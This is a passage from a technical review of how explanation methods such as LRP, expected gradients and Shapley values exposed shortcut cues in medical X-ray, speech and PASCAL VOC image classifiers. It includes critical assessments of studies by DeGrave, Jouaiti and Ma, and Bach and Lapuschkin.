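The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on data from the hospitals it was trained on, but none of the gain carried over to Indiana. It is less certain that performance in Indiana fell, because only 39 of the Indiana pictures showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest score (0.55 to 0.73) overlaps with the one for the balanced set (0.65 to 0.82).

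This experiment used no explanation method. The study's heatmaps explain a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH pictures. On individual pictures, the heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Delzer and Bender, who cite the study, describe a pneumonia network that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers. The evidence for that is indirect, because the study shows that the token identifies the hospital and that pneumonia networks use the hospital when it predicts the disease, but Zech and colleagues did not test how removing the token affected the pneumonia score.

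Removing it would probably not have been enough. The heatmaps divided each picture into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH picture with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in equipment, image processing or file compression leave traces throughout the picture.

The same problem can occur within one hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered how the network could tell the departments apart only when they looked through the images themselves. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

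Testing at other hospitals can't expose every such cue. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so tubes appear in many images labelled "collapsed lung". A network that detects the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones a diagnosis would help.

### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

In the first months of the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many groups had taken their positive and negative X-rays from different collections, so any systematic difference between the collections also separated positive from negative X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup. Their negatives were mainly 112,120 X-rays from the NIH, and their positives came from an online collection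 of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers.

The network DeGrave and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out pictures from these sources and 0.76 on pictures from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. They describe this as losing half of its performance, which is right if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of guessing. They expected a network trained on the Spanish pictures to generalize better, because the positive and negative pictures came from the same region and research team. But that network's AUC was 0.995 on Spanish pictures and 0.70 on the first set.

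A drop like this can have other causes. For example, pictures from scientific papers may show unusually clear signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients whose lungs looked normal. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish data, counting a picture as positive only if a radiologist had noted possible signs of the disease. The gap remained, and replacing the network with simpler models did not shrink it.

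To find the cues, they used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines instead of using just one. Their baselines were COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows, the edges of the picture and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19.

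DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative picture. The network's scores were in log odds, like the toy classifier's. With the marker from the positive picture, the negative picture's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the confidence in COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. The positive picture's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a confidence of about 99%. The marker therefore had a large effect in both pictures, but other evidence in the positive one kept its prediction unchanged.

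As a control, they exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size in each picture. None of these exchanges changed the positive picture's score as much as exchanging the marker did, and only four did in the negative picture. In another pair of pictures, they swapped markers that the heatmaps had not highlighted, and the scores barely moved. Few studies include this second control. It is particularly useful because it suggests that the heatmaps highlighted markers that affected the score and not those that didn't, but it covers only two pictures.

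The heatmaps also pointed to the position of the patients' shoulders, a cue that would have been hard to guess. The shoulders tended to be at the upper edge of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. Copying the shoulders of a COVID-negative patient into the top corners raised the score from −11.24 to −4.77, a larger increase than nearly all random patches produced. The confidence in COVID-19 was still below 1%, so shoulder position contributed to the prediction but did not determine it.

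A further check used generative networks trained to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The networks added and removed markers and altered the borders, but they also changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, with AUCs of 0.14 and 0.11. This shows that the alterations included most of what the classifiers used, but not how much of the effect came from the changes to the lungs.

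DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of COVID-19. They reason that half of it disappeared on outside data and that some of the rest could depend on cues, such as the patient's position, that differ in the same way in both data sets. That is plausible, but they did not directly measure how much of the performance came from the lungs. They also worked with reconstructions, because developers had usually published instructions for building their models but not the trained models, as DeGrave explained to Physics World in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The team built and audited hundreds of variations on a typical design.

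### Cues inside the lungs

The location of the evidence in a chest X-ray doesn't reveal whether a classifier is responding to disease, even when a heatmap is concentrated on the lungs. *Automatic COVID-19 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2021) set every pixel outside the lungs to zero. This changed neither the networks' performance nor their tendency to learn which collection an image came from. Haynes and colleagues later covered the lungs instead and found that some COVID-19 classifiers performed just as well, so traces of the source can evidently be both inside and outside the lungs.

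*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID-19 diagnosis* (2021) shows how badly such a classifier can fail. A network learned to separate COVID-19 X-rays from normal ones, with all the normal ones coming from the NIH. Testing it with normal X-rays from a different collection exposed the problem without a heatmap. The network still recognised 96% of the COVID-19 X-rays, but it also labelled almost every normal one as COVID-19. It had apparently learned to treat any X-ray that did not look like an NIH image as COVID-19.

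Some differences between collections have no location in the image, so a heatmap would be a poor tool for finding them, as with the sepia-toned pictures. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that are each trained to recognise a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative pictures in a data set, a classifier could use that property as a cue. These networks detected differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, and in neither property in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method examines the data and not a particular classifier, so it doesn't show whether a given model uses the cue.

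Recent medical studies still often check which parts of an image an explanation highlights. In 2026, *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* used Grad-CAM on networks that look for schizophrenia in brain scans, and compared how much of each map's intensity lay inside and outside the brain. A large share outside is a useful warning that the network relies on irrelevant content, but a small share is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a difference between scanners could affect the brain's pixels as much as the background. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, also from 2026, more directly examines how predictions and heatmaps shift when the frame around the picture changes.

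### Silence in clinical speech recordings

Researchers hope to diagnose conditions such as dementia, depression and Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) write that Liu and colleagues (2024) detected Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% accuracy using a classifier that received only the silent parts of recordings from the Pitt corpus. Something about the microphone, the room or the processing must have differed between the patients and the healthy speakers.

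Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same problem in five other data sets. They used speech-detection software to remove all speech from the recordings, joined the remaining pieces and trained a classifier on them. They did this with two fixed sets of measurements, one of 6,373 and one of 88, and with features from wav2vec 2.0, a deep model for speech. Nobody appeared in both the training and the test data. Each cell below gives the weighted F1 score for the full recording, then for silence alone. This score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with a maximum of 1.

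| Data set and task | 6,373 measurements | 88 measurements | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, slurred speech (dysarthria) | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| DAIC-WoZ, depression | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's disease | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.46 |
| UCLASS, place of recording | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.89 |

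Some rows in the table are weaker evidence than others. In TORGO, classifiers scored higher on silence than on speech with every set of features, but the data set has only 15 speakers, so testing on a fifth of them means testing on three people. The "silent" parts may also contain breaths, which would be a real symptom because dysarthria can affect breathing. The depression scores are close to the weighted F1 score of about 0.66 that a classifier would get by always answering "not depressed", since about 76% of the participants were not depressed.

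Neurovoz is more informative because its two groups are nearly equal in size and its makers report using the same equipment and conditions for everyone. Silence alone still gave scores between 0.65 and 0.71. After Jouaiti and Ma filtered out background noise, the scores for silence fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, which suggests that much of the information was in the noise. In MDVR-KCL, the classifiers needed the speech, at least in the unfiltered recordings. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the task was to identify where each recording was made. Like the result from the network that identified the hospital, this shows that information about the location is available, but not that a diagnostic classifier has used it.

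All of these results come from removing part of the input. Jouaiti and Ma used an explanation method on only one data set, TORGO, where loudness measurements had the highest Shapley values. Loudness depends on the speaker, the distance to the microphone and the recording level. They therefore adjusted all the recordings to the same overall level and trained again. Measurements related to resonance and the shape of the sound spectrum now had the highest Shapley values, but the score for full recordings was 0.83, about the same as before, and silence alone still gave 0.92.

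The first classifier may still have used loudness. A retrained classifier can find a substitute, so an unchanged score shows only that loudness was not necessary. Finding out whether the original classifier used it would require changing the loudness of test recordings without retraining the classifier. The experiment does show that removing the cue an explanation ranks first may leave other unwanted cues in place, just as the newsgroup classifier relied on people's names once the headers were gone.

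### The selection problem

In several of these cases, people could have discovered the reliance without an explanation. Tests on outside data revealed it in the newsgroup classifier and the COVID-19 networks, and tests on silence revealed it in the speech classifiers. Such tests work well when someone has data from another source or knows of a part of the input that should contain no information. Attributions added details, such as "Posting" or the position of the shoulders, that developers need to know what to change. Attributions could matter more for a cue like the chest tube, because a classifier that relies on it would still pass a test at another hospital, although none of these studies demonstrated that.

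The number of discoveries does not show that explanations usually reveal this kind of problem. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, has a long table of cases from many fields, listing the spurious cue, the problem it caused and the references for each. Such a table leaves out audits in which the explanations looked fine but the classifier was relying on an artefact, because usually nobody knows about them, including the people who carried them out.

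A method's detection rate is the number of classifiers it exposed as relying on irrelevant content, divided by the number that did rely on it. The published cases give only the number exposed, so they can't establish the rate. For example, 50 published successes would mean a rate of 50% if 100 of the classifiers that researchers examined relied on irrelevant content, but 5% if 1,000 did.

The cases are also not a random sample of classifiers or cues. DeGrave and colleagues chose data in which they expected problems, because the positive and negative pictures came from different places. A letter in the corner of an X-ray is easier to recognise in a heatmap and to illustrate in a paper than a slight difference in sharpness. The literature therefore probably over-represents cues that are visible, confined to one spot and obviously irrelevant, which are the ones attributions are best suited to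 finding.

Audits that report every data set they examined are less affected. Jouaiti and Ma included the data set in which silence mostly failed to predict the diagnosis, and the "detectives" found nothing in three of four collections. But these audits estimate how common the cues are, and neither relied on attributions to find them. Measuring how often explanations reveal a misleading cue requires classifiers whose cue is known in advance. Using such classifiers, Delzer and Bender found that an automated search through heatmaps had difficulty with complex cues and with data in which very few examples broke the pattern.

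## How did a shallow and a deep image classifier compare on the same photographs?

A comparison of two image classifiers revealed the copyright tag on the horse pictures. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, presented at a conference in 2016, Bach and colleagues ran a shallow feature-based model and a deep model on the same test photographs and used LRP to see what each relied on. Lapuschkin and colleagues extended the work in 2019. (Sebastian Lapuschkin, the first author of both studies, had earlier published as Sebastian Bach.) Because the photographs were the same, any difference between the two models' heatmaps for a photograph must come from the models or from how the researchers applied LRP.

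The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 pictures and 20 categories, such as "person", "boat" and "sofa". A picture can have several labels, so each model computes a separate score for every category and assigns each category whose score is above zero. The dataset also includes a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object. Neither model used the boxes in training, but the researchers could use them afterwards to check whether the evidence lay on the object.

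### The two models

The shallow model turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, its Fisher vector, and gives each number a weight. It first shrinks the picture so that neither side is longer than 480 pixels and discards the colour. It then describes tens of thousands of overlapping square patches, each 16, 24, 32 or 40 pixels wide, with SIFT descriptors, a standard way of recording edges. A SIFT descriptor divides its patch into 4 by 4 cells and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within every cell, which gives 128 numbers. Principal component analysis then compresses the 128 numbers to 80.

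To compare patches across pictures, the model uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes all the patches in the training pictures as a blend of 256 overlapping clusters, each representing a typical kind of patch. Each cluster k has a mean μₖ and a spread σₖ for each of the 80 numbers that describe a patch. A new patch l belongs to each cluster k to a degree γₖ(l), and these degrees add up to one.

The Fisher vector records how the patches in a picture differ from the clusters they belong to. For every cluster and each of the 80 numbers, it contains the average over all patches of two quantities, given here without their constant factors:

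γₖ(l) × (l − μₖ)/σₖ

γₖ(l) × [((l − μₖ)/σₖ)² − 1]

Suppose a cluster has a mean of 5 and a spread of 2 for one of the numbers, and three patches that belong entirely to it have values of 6, 7 and 8. Their deviations from the mean are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 spreads, so the upper formula gives an average of 1.0. The lower formula gives −0.75, 0 and 1.25, which average 0.17. These patches therefore have higher values than is typical for the cluster and lie slightly further from its mean than usual. With two averages for each of the 80 numbers in each of the 256 clusters, the complete list has about 41,000 entries.

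Averaging discards the position of every patch. To keep a little of this information, the model computes a separate list for each of eight areas: the whole picture, three strips and four quarters. The eight lists together contain about 330,000 entries. Because the bottom left quarter has its own list, the classifier can learn to give weight to a pattern there and ignore it elsewhere.

The model then normalises the list by replacing each entry with its square root, keeping the sign, so that a few large entries don't dominate, and scaling the whole list to a length of one. Finally, a linear support vector machine, the only step that learns from the labels, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results.

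The deep model was a convolutional network already trained to recognise the thousand categories of ImageNet. Bach and colleagues gave it 20 outputs and fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on PASCAL pictures. It received colour pictures of 227 by 227 pixels, with less fine detail than the shallow model received. The two models were tested on the same photographs but trained on different PASCAL pictures. The shallow model used the 2007 training set, while the network used the 2012 set, from which the researchers cut ten overlapping or mirrored crops per picture, 115,300 in total.

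### Carrying relevance back through a Fisher vector

For the shallow model, LRP goes through the steps in reverse. It starts with the support vector machine, which is a weighted sum. Each entry d of the normalised Fisher vector φ receives its own term of that sum and an equal share of the bias b:

R_d = w_d × φ_d + b/D

where w_d is the entry's weight and D is the number of entries.

Next, LRP divides the relevance of each entry among the patches in proportion to what they contributed to it. If the entry in the example above has a relevance of 0.6, the patches with deviations of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 receive 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The general formula is

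R_l = Σ_d [m_d(l) / (Σ_l′ m_d(l′) ± ε)] × R_d

where m_d(l) is the contribution of patch l to entry d. This is the ε rule.

Fisher vectors need the ε because patches can deviate from the mean in opposite directions. If two patches contribute 1.5 and −1.4, their sum is only 0.1, and without ε the relevance of 0.6 would turn into 9.0 for one patch and −8.4 for the other. An ε of 0.9 reduces these to 0.9 and −0.84. But they now add up to 0.06, so nine-tenths of the relevance has disappeared. The researchers accepted this loss and set ε to 100 for their heatmaps. (Real pictures have many thousands of patches, so the sums can be much larger than in this example.)

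The last step spreads the relevance of each patch evenly over its pixels. For example, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with a relevance of 0.256 gives each pixel 0.001. LRP does not trace the patch's relevance back to individual pixels, so the shallow model's heatmaps look blurred, while the network's follow thin outlines.

In a companion paper, *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) sharpened the shallow model's heatmaps by first dividing each patch's relevance among its 16 cells. For a picture of a chair, the coarse heatmap was hard to read, but the finer one showed that the model mostly used the chair's structure. In a picture of a dog in the snow, the shallow model reacted to the dog's eyes and to black pebbles that resembled eyes, while the deep model reacted to an arrangement that looked like a dog's face, with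 a nose below the eyes.

Bach and colleagues tested whether LRP's relevance values were meaningful for Fisher vectors by replacing patch descriptors with random ones drawn from the Gaussian mixture and recording how the classifier's score changed. The score fell faster when they replaced the most relevant patches first than when they replaced patches in random order. This rules out meaningless heatmaps, but random order is a weak baseline.

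### Sheep and boats

The researchers measured performance by average precision. A model ranks all the test pictures by their score for a category. For each picture that belongs to the category, one calculates the share of pictures ranked at or above it that belong to the category. Average precision is roughly the mean of these shares. If the only three horse pictures rank first, second and fourth, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average precision is about 92%.

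Over the 20 categories, the shallow model's mean was 59.99% and the deep model's was 72.12%. (The caption of the conference paper's results table gives 55.99%, but this is a misprint, since the figures in the table average 59.99%.) The makers of the shallow model's software had reported 61.69%, so the version Bach and colleagues used was not badly built. The deep model did better in every category except "chair", where it was less than one point behind.

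The difference was large for "sheep", at 49.58% for the shallow model and 74.04% for the deep one. In two example pictures, the shallow model's relevance was on the texture of the wool rather than the animal's shape, with some positive relevance on the grass and some negative relevance on a person's face. The deep model's relevance followed the outline of the sheep, with none on the grass, the face or the wool.

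Bach and colleagues attribute most of the network's advantage in recognising sheep to its ability to model their shape. The heatmaps are consistent with this explanation, but two pictures are too few to establish it. The network could also use colour and had earlier been trained on ImageNet, and nobody altered the sheep's outlines or wool to see which change affected the scores.

For "boat", average precision was much closer, at 70.88% and 77.20%, but the heatmaps differed even more. The deep model relied on the boats, while the shallow model relied on the water below and around them. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the shallow model did this in almost every boat picture. Boats below the horizon received negative relevance because they hid part of the water. A person standing in front of the water also received negative relevance, although almost a third of the boat pictures are also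 labelled "person". For the deep model, people sitting or working on a boat often counted in favour of "boat".

Lapuschkin and colleagues also gave both models a picture of a shipwreck on land. The deep model still found evidence for "boat" in the outline of the wreck. The shallow model found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane". That prediction makes sense because the model recognised aeroplanes partly by plain sky in the top left and top right quarters of the picture. Anything that interrupted the sky, such as a tree or part of the aeroplane, received negative relevance.

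The wreck is a single picture, and it differs from ordinary boat pictures in more than its lack of water. Bach and colleagues expected the shallow model to perform drastically worse on boats out of the water, but they did not test it on a set of such pictures. Still, the wreck, the negative relevance on boats and the focus on water throughout the collection all suggest that the model's average precision of 70.88% mainly reflected its ability to find water.

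### The horse tag

For "horse", the two models were almost equal, at 80.45% for the shallow one and 81.60% for the deep one. In a tagged picture, the deep model's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the shallow model's was brightest in the lower left corner. This led the researchers to examine the corner and then the dataset. A fifth of the horse pictures, in both the training and test data, had the tag at the bottom or bottom left, and these pictures all came from the same online collection of horse photographs.

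Samek and Müller write that a single test picture can be enough to expose this kind of mistake, though it has to be a tagged one. Someone checking the heatmaps of ten randomly chosen horse pictures would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one with a tag (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The bottom left corner also stood out when Bach and colleagues averaged the shallow model's heatmaps over a random sample of horse pictures. The deep model's average heatmap was brightest near the centre.

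The editing tests provided stronger evidence. Removing the tag lowered the shallow model's score so far that it no longer recognised a horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared, but the heatmap was otherwise unchanged. The deep model's prediction and heatmap hardly changed, so the edit had not made the picture hard to recognise.

In the opposite test, Lapuschkin and colleagues added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the shallow model classified it as a horse. The model correctly found no horse in the same picture without the tag, so the meadow was not enough by itself. Grass is common in pictures of horses, though, so the meadow may have helped, and a car on a city street would have been a harder test.

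The researchers did not report a random-patch control like the one DeGrave and colleagues later used for the X-ray markers. Removing the tag changes the texture of the corner, and a model built on patch statistics might react to that change. But this is unlikely to explain why inserting a tag makes the model classify an image as a horse. The results of the two edits support each other, and the main weakness is the small number of published examples.

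Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the horse pictures in the whole test set into those with and without a tag and measured recall, the share of horses that a model identifies. The shallow model's recall was considerably higher for the tagged pictures, while the deep model's was about the same for both. If the tagged pictures were easier to classify for another reason, such as better photography, the deep model's recall should have been higher for them too.

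The shallow model must have had ways of finding horses other than the tag. Tagged pictures are a fifth of the horse pictures. Even if they all ranked at the very top, with a precision of 1, the precision at the remaining horse pictures would have to average about 0.76 for the overall figure to reach 80.45%. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the model would probably fail to detect horses in real-world data, but these numbers support only a weaker claim, that without the tag it would lose its advantage on a fifth of the pictures.

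The shallow model also relied on other irrelevant cues. Many of the untagged pictures come from riding competitions, and it used the hurdles in them as evidence for "horse". The heatmaps showed that the deep model used the jumping horses and the riders' knees instead, although both models had higher recall on pictures with hurdles. These pictures tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, a pose that may have been easier for the deep model to recognize. Recall alone would have been misleading here, because it rises in the same way whether a model uses the hurdles or the pose that occurs with them. The heatmaps distinguish the two, though the researchers did not confirm this by removing hurdles from pictures.

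### Measuring context with the outside-inside relevance ratio

Bach and colleagues used the bounding boxes to turn the heatmaps into a number for every category. The outside-inside relevance ratio, μ, is the average relevance per pixel outside the object's box divided by the average inside it:

μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the box) / (average relevance per pixel inside the box)

Only positive relevance counts, and if a picture contains several objects of the category, all their boxes count as inside. The researchers computed the ratio for each picture and averaged it over the category.

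If a picture has 10,000 pixels, 2,000 of them inside the box, and the positive relevance inside the box adds up to 4.0, it averages 0.002 per pixel there. If the positive relevance outside adds up to 8.0, it averages 0.001 over the other 8,000 pixels, and the outside-to-inside ratio is 0.5. Two-thirds of the positive relevance lies outside the box in this example, so a ratio below 1 doesn't mean that most of the evidence lies on the object.

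The ratio also depends on which pixels are averaged. Suppose the box still has a total relevance of 4.0, a tag of 100 pixels outside it has another 4.0, and no other pixels have any. Averaging over all 8,000 pixels outside the box gives 0.0005 per pixel and a ratio of 0.25. Averaging over only the 100 with positive relevance gives 0.04 per pixel and a ratio of 20, assuming that every pixel in the box has positive relevance. The formula in the conference paper averages over all pixels, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues' 2019 definition averages over only those with positive relevance.

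These are the ratios from the conference paper for 11 of the 20 categories, with average precision in percent:

| Category | Precision, shallow | Precision, deep | Ratio, shallow | Ratio, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
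| Car | 80.96 | 86.30 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Train | 82.71 | 87.07 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Person | 85.10 | 92.43 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Dining table | 58.06 | 64.62 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Sofa | 49.31 | 49.48 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chair | 51.92 | 51.04 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Average of all 20 | 59.99 | 72.12 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The shallow model's ratio for "boat" confirms what its heatmaps showed. On average, pixels outside the boat's box carried slightly more evidence than pixels inside it. "Aeroplane" had the next highest ratio because of the sky, which probably also explains the ratio for "bird".

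On average, the deep model had the lower ratio, but boats, aeroplanes and birds account for about three-quarters of the difference. Without them, the averages are 0.36 for the shallow model and 0.33 for the deep one. The deep model's ratio was higher in 8 of the 20 categories: bicycle, bottle, car, chair, dining table, person, sofa and train. Some of these differences are tiny, but those for "chair" and "person" are not. Chairs, tables and sofas often appear in the same pictures, so a network can learn to use one as evidence for another. The companion paper describes the deep model using a chandelier as evidence for "chair" in living rooms, while the shallow model relied on simpler features.

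The ratio would not have exposed the horse tag. The shallow model's ratio for "horse" was 0.40, slightly below its average and only the eighth highest of the 20. Four-fifths of the horse pictures have no tag, and in the rest it covers few pixels. The ratio is better at detecting a cue that fills much of the background in most pictures, such as water or sky.

A low ratio doesn't show that a model has learned the target concept, either. The shallow model's ratio for "sheep" was only 0.25, because the wool is inside the box. The ratio would be low whether a model recognised a sheep's shape or its wool. Bach and colleagues also point out that the box around a long object at an angle, such as an aeroplane taking off, contains a lot of background, so evidence from the sky inside that box would count as evidence from the aeroplane.

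Comparing the two models' ratios requires some caution. The researchers used the ε rule for the Fisher vectors and the αβ rule for the network, so some of the difference may come from the rules. The shallow model's patches are also up to 40 pixels wide, and when a patch crosses the edge of a box, part of its relevance falls outside even if the evidence came from the object. This could slightly raise the shallow model's ratio for every class, but it could not explain why its boat detector gives boats negative relevance.

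Lapuschkin and colleagues cautiously suggest that models may perform better on the categories where they rely on the object. The published figures support this for the deep model, with a correlation of about −0.6 between average precision and the ratio. For the shallow model, the correlation is close to zero, or about −0.5 without boats and aeroplanes, which the researchers treat as outliers in one of their trend lines. But the shallow model used context most in these two categories and still did well, so leaving them out removes the cases that matter most for judging whether good performance shows that a model relies on the object.

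### What the researchers concluded

In the conference paper, Bach and colleagues conclude that the shallow model "compensates its lack of depth by the use of contextual information", including possible artefacts. They warn that tests can overstate how well such a model generalises if the test and training pictures share the same context. They say deep networks "base their decision on the actual object to detect" and ignore the context. They attribute this to the deep networks' greater accuracy, which reduces their need for context, and to their having learned many categories together. They recommend using heatmaps when collecting data and choosing between models.

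The evidence for the warning about the shallow model is strong, particularly for boats and horses. But the claim that deep networks ignore context is too broad even for the network tested, which had ratios of 0.68 for "chair" and 0.61 for "sofa". By 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues had automatically sorted large numbers of heatmaps and found that the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the pictures, even though its ratio was lowest for "aeroplane".

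Other deep networks have learned to use the horse tag itself. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, introduced a way to compute many heatmaps for one prediction, each from a slightly different version of the network. A pixel that is positive at the 5th percentile is positive in 95% of the heatmaps. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) shows such heatmaps for two tagged horse pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007, and the tag is highly relevant in 95% of the heatmaps. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a deep network learned to separate the PASCAL horses from ImageNet pictures. Its heatmaps highlighted tags, bars, grids and fences, and the horses did not get the highest values.

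Watermarks have remained a problem for image classifiers beyond this collection. ImageNet, on which many networks are trained before fine-tuning, contains a significant number of watermarked pictures. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) examined how much popular ImageNet networks had learned to respond to watermarks, and proposed ignoring the most watermark-sensitive internal features when fine-tuning such a network. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports a controlled test in which adding a watermark to clean pictures consistently pushed a deep network's predictions towards the category "rook". *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026) still lists watermarks among the shortcuts of image classifiers.

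## Does depth itself make a classifier rely on the right content?

The 2016 paper *Analyzing Classifiers* concluded that the shallow model used context to make up for its lack of depth. But the two models differed in several other ways, and most of these could have affected which cues each model learned.

### What else differed between the two models

| | Shallow model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
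| Earlier training | None | ImageNet, with a thousand categories |
| PASCAL training pictures | 2007 set | 2012 set, ten crops per picture |
| Input | Greyscale, up to 480 pixels a side | Colour, 227 by 227 pixels |
| Position | Separate features for eight areas | No separate areas, and half the crops mirrored |
| Categories | Twenty classifiers trained separately | One network for all twenty |
| LRP rules | ε rule, with equal shares for all pixels in a patch | αβ rule |

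Cutting out the horse tag changed the shallow model's prediction but left the deep model's almost unchanged. That test does not depend on LRP, so the LRP rules can't explain why the models treat the tag differently.

The separate areas probably made the tag easier for the shallow model to use. If the tag makes up 1% of the patches in the whole picture, it makes up 4% of those in the bottom left quarter. The network's mirrored crops showed the tag back to front and in the opposite corner. The network may also have had fewer examples of the tag to learn from. The published figure of one tagged horse picture in five covers only the pictures used to train and test the shallow model, and the tag may have been rarer in the 2012 pictures. Fine detail, such as the sheep's wool, was also harder for the network to detect.

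The researchers used a few large crops of each picture, which made it easier for the network to use context, because they wanted to know whether a network would use the background when it was in view. Some networks of the time instead classified hundreds of small patches from each picture, which leaves little background in view.

The researchers' explanation changed between 2016 and 2019. In 2016 they credited depth, the network's higher accuracy and its training on many categories together. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues gave three causes, and depth was not among them. First, the separate areas encourage a classifier to rely on whichever part of the picture best predicts the label. Second, the 2007 training set is small and lacks variety, and some of its labels often occur together. Third, the network had already learned about similar things from ImageNet, which has categories for zebras,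 sorrel horses and several breeds of cat, so fine-tuning mostly had to regroup what it could already recognise. All three are plausible, but Lapuschkin and colleagues did not test them separately, for instance by training the network from scratch on the 2007 pictures.

### Three networks trained on ImageNet

Another comparison in the 2016 paper avoids most of these problems. It uses the outside-inside relevance ratios of three networks, all trained on ImageNet's thousand categories. CaffeNet (the starting point for the paper's PASCAL network) and VGG-CNN-S each have eight layers of learned weights, and GoogLeNet has 22. GoogLeNet was the most accurate and used much less context than CaffeNet. In a picture of a motor scooter, it also reacted least to the edge between the dark trees and the sky.

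This is the paper's best evidence for depth, but it is weak. Three networks with only two different depths can't establish a trend, and GoogLeNet also differs from the other two in its types of layers. The researchers warn that the layer types may themselves make heatmaps sparser, which could lower the ratio without any change in the cues the network uses. ImageNet's bounding boxes also often cover only part of the object, so some of the relevance counted as context was on the object. Covering the backgrounds and measuring the change in each network's scores would have been a more direct test.

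### Deep networks that see only small patches

A Fisher vector summarises small patches and mostly ignores their arrangement, whereas a deep network can combine information from the whole picture. To separate depth from this wider view, Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built deep networks limited to small patches.

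They started with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and replaced most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which take no input from neighbouring positions. In the resulting networks, called BagNets, each feature depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The network scores every patch for every category and averages the results:

score for category c = (1/N) × Σₚ w_c · h(p)

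Here h(p) is a list of 2,048 learned features of patch p, w_c is the list of weights for category c, and N is the number of patches. Because the score is a plain average over patches, we can compute each patch's contribution exactly and produce a BagNet's heatmap without a separate method such as LRP.

Brendel and Bethge counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. By this measure, the BagNet with 33-pixel patches was right 87.6% of the time, although each patch covers only 2% of the picture. With 17-pixel patches it was right 80.5% of the time, about the same as AlexNet, the design CaffeNet is based on. The best older models that counted hand-designed patch features had reached about 75%.

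In ten randomly chosen test pictures, most of the BagNets' evidence was on the objects, and the networks made little use of the forest behind a deer. So a classifier that works from small patches doesn't have to rely on the background the way the shallow model relied on water and sky. But BagNets did use irrelevant content when it predicted the class well. For instance, they often identified the tench by an angler's fingers in front of a greenish background.

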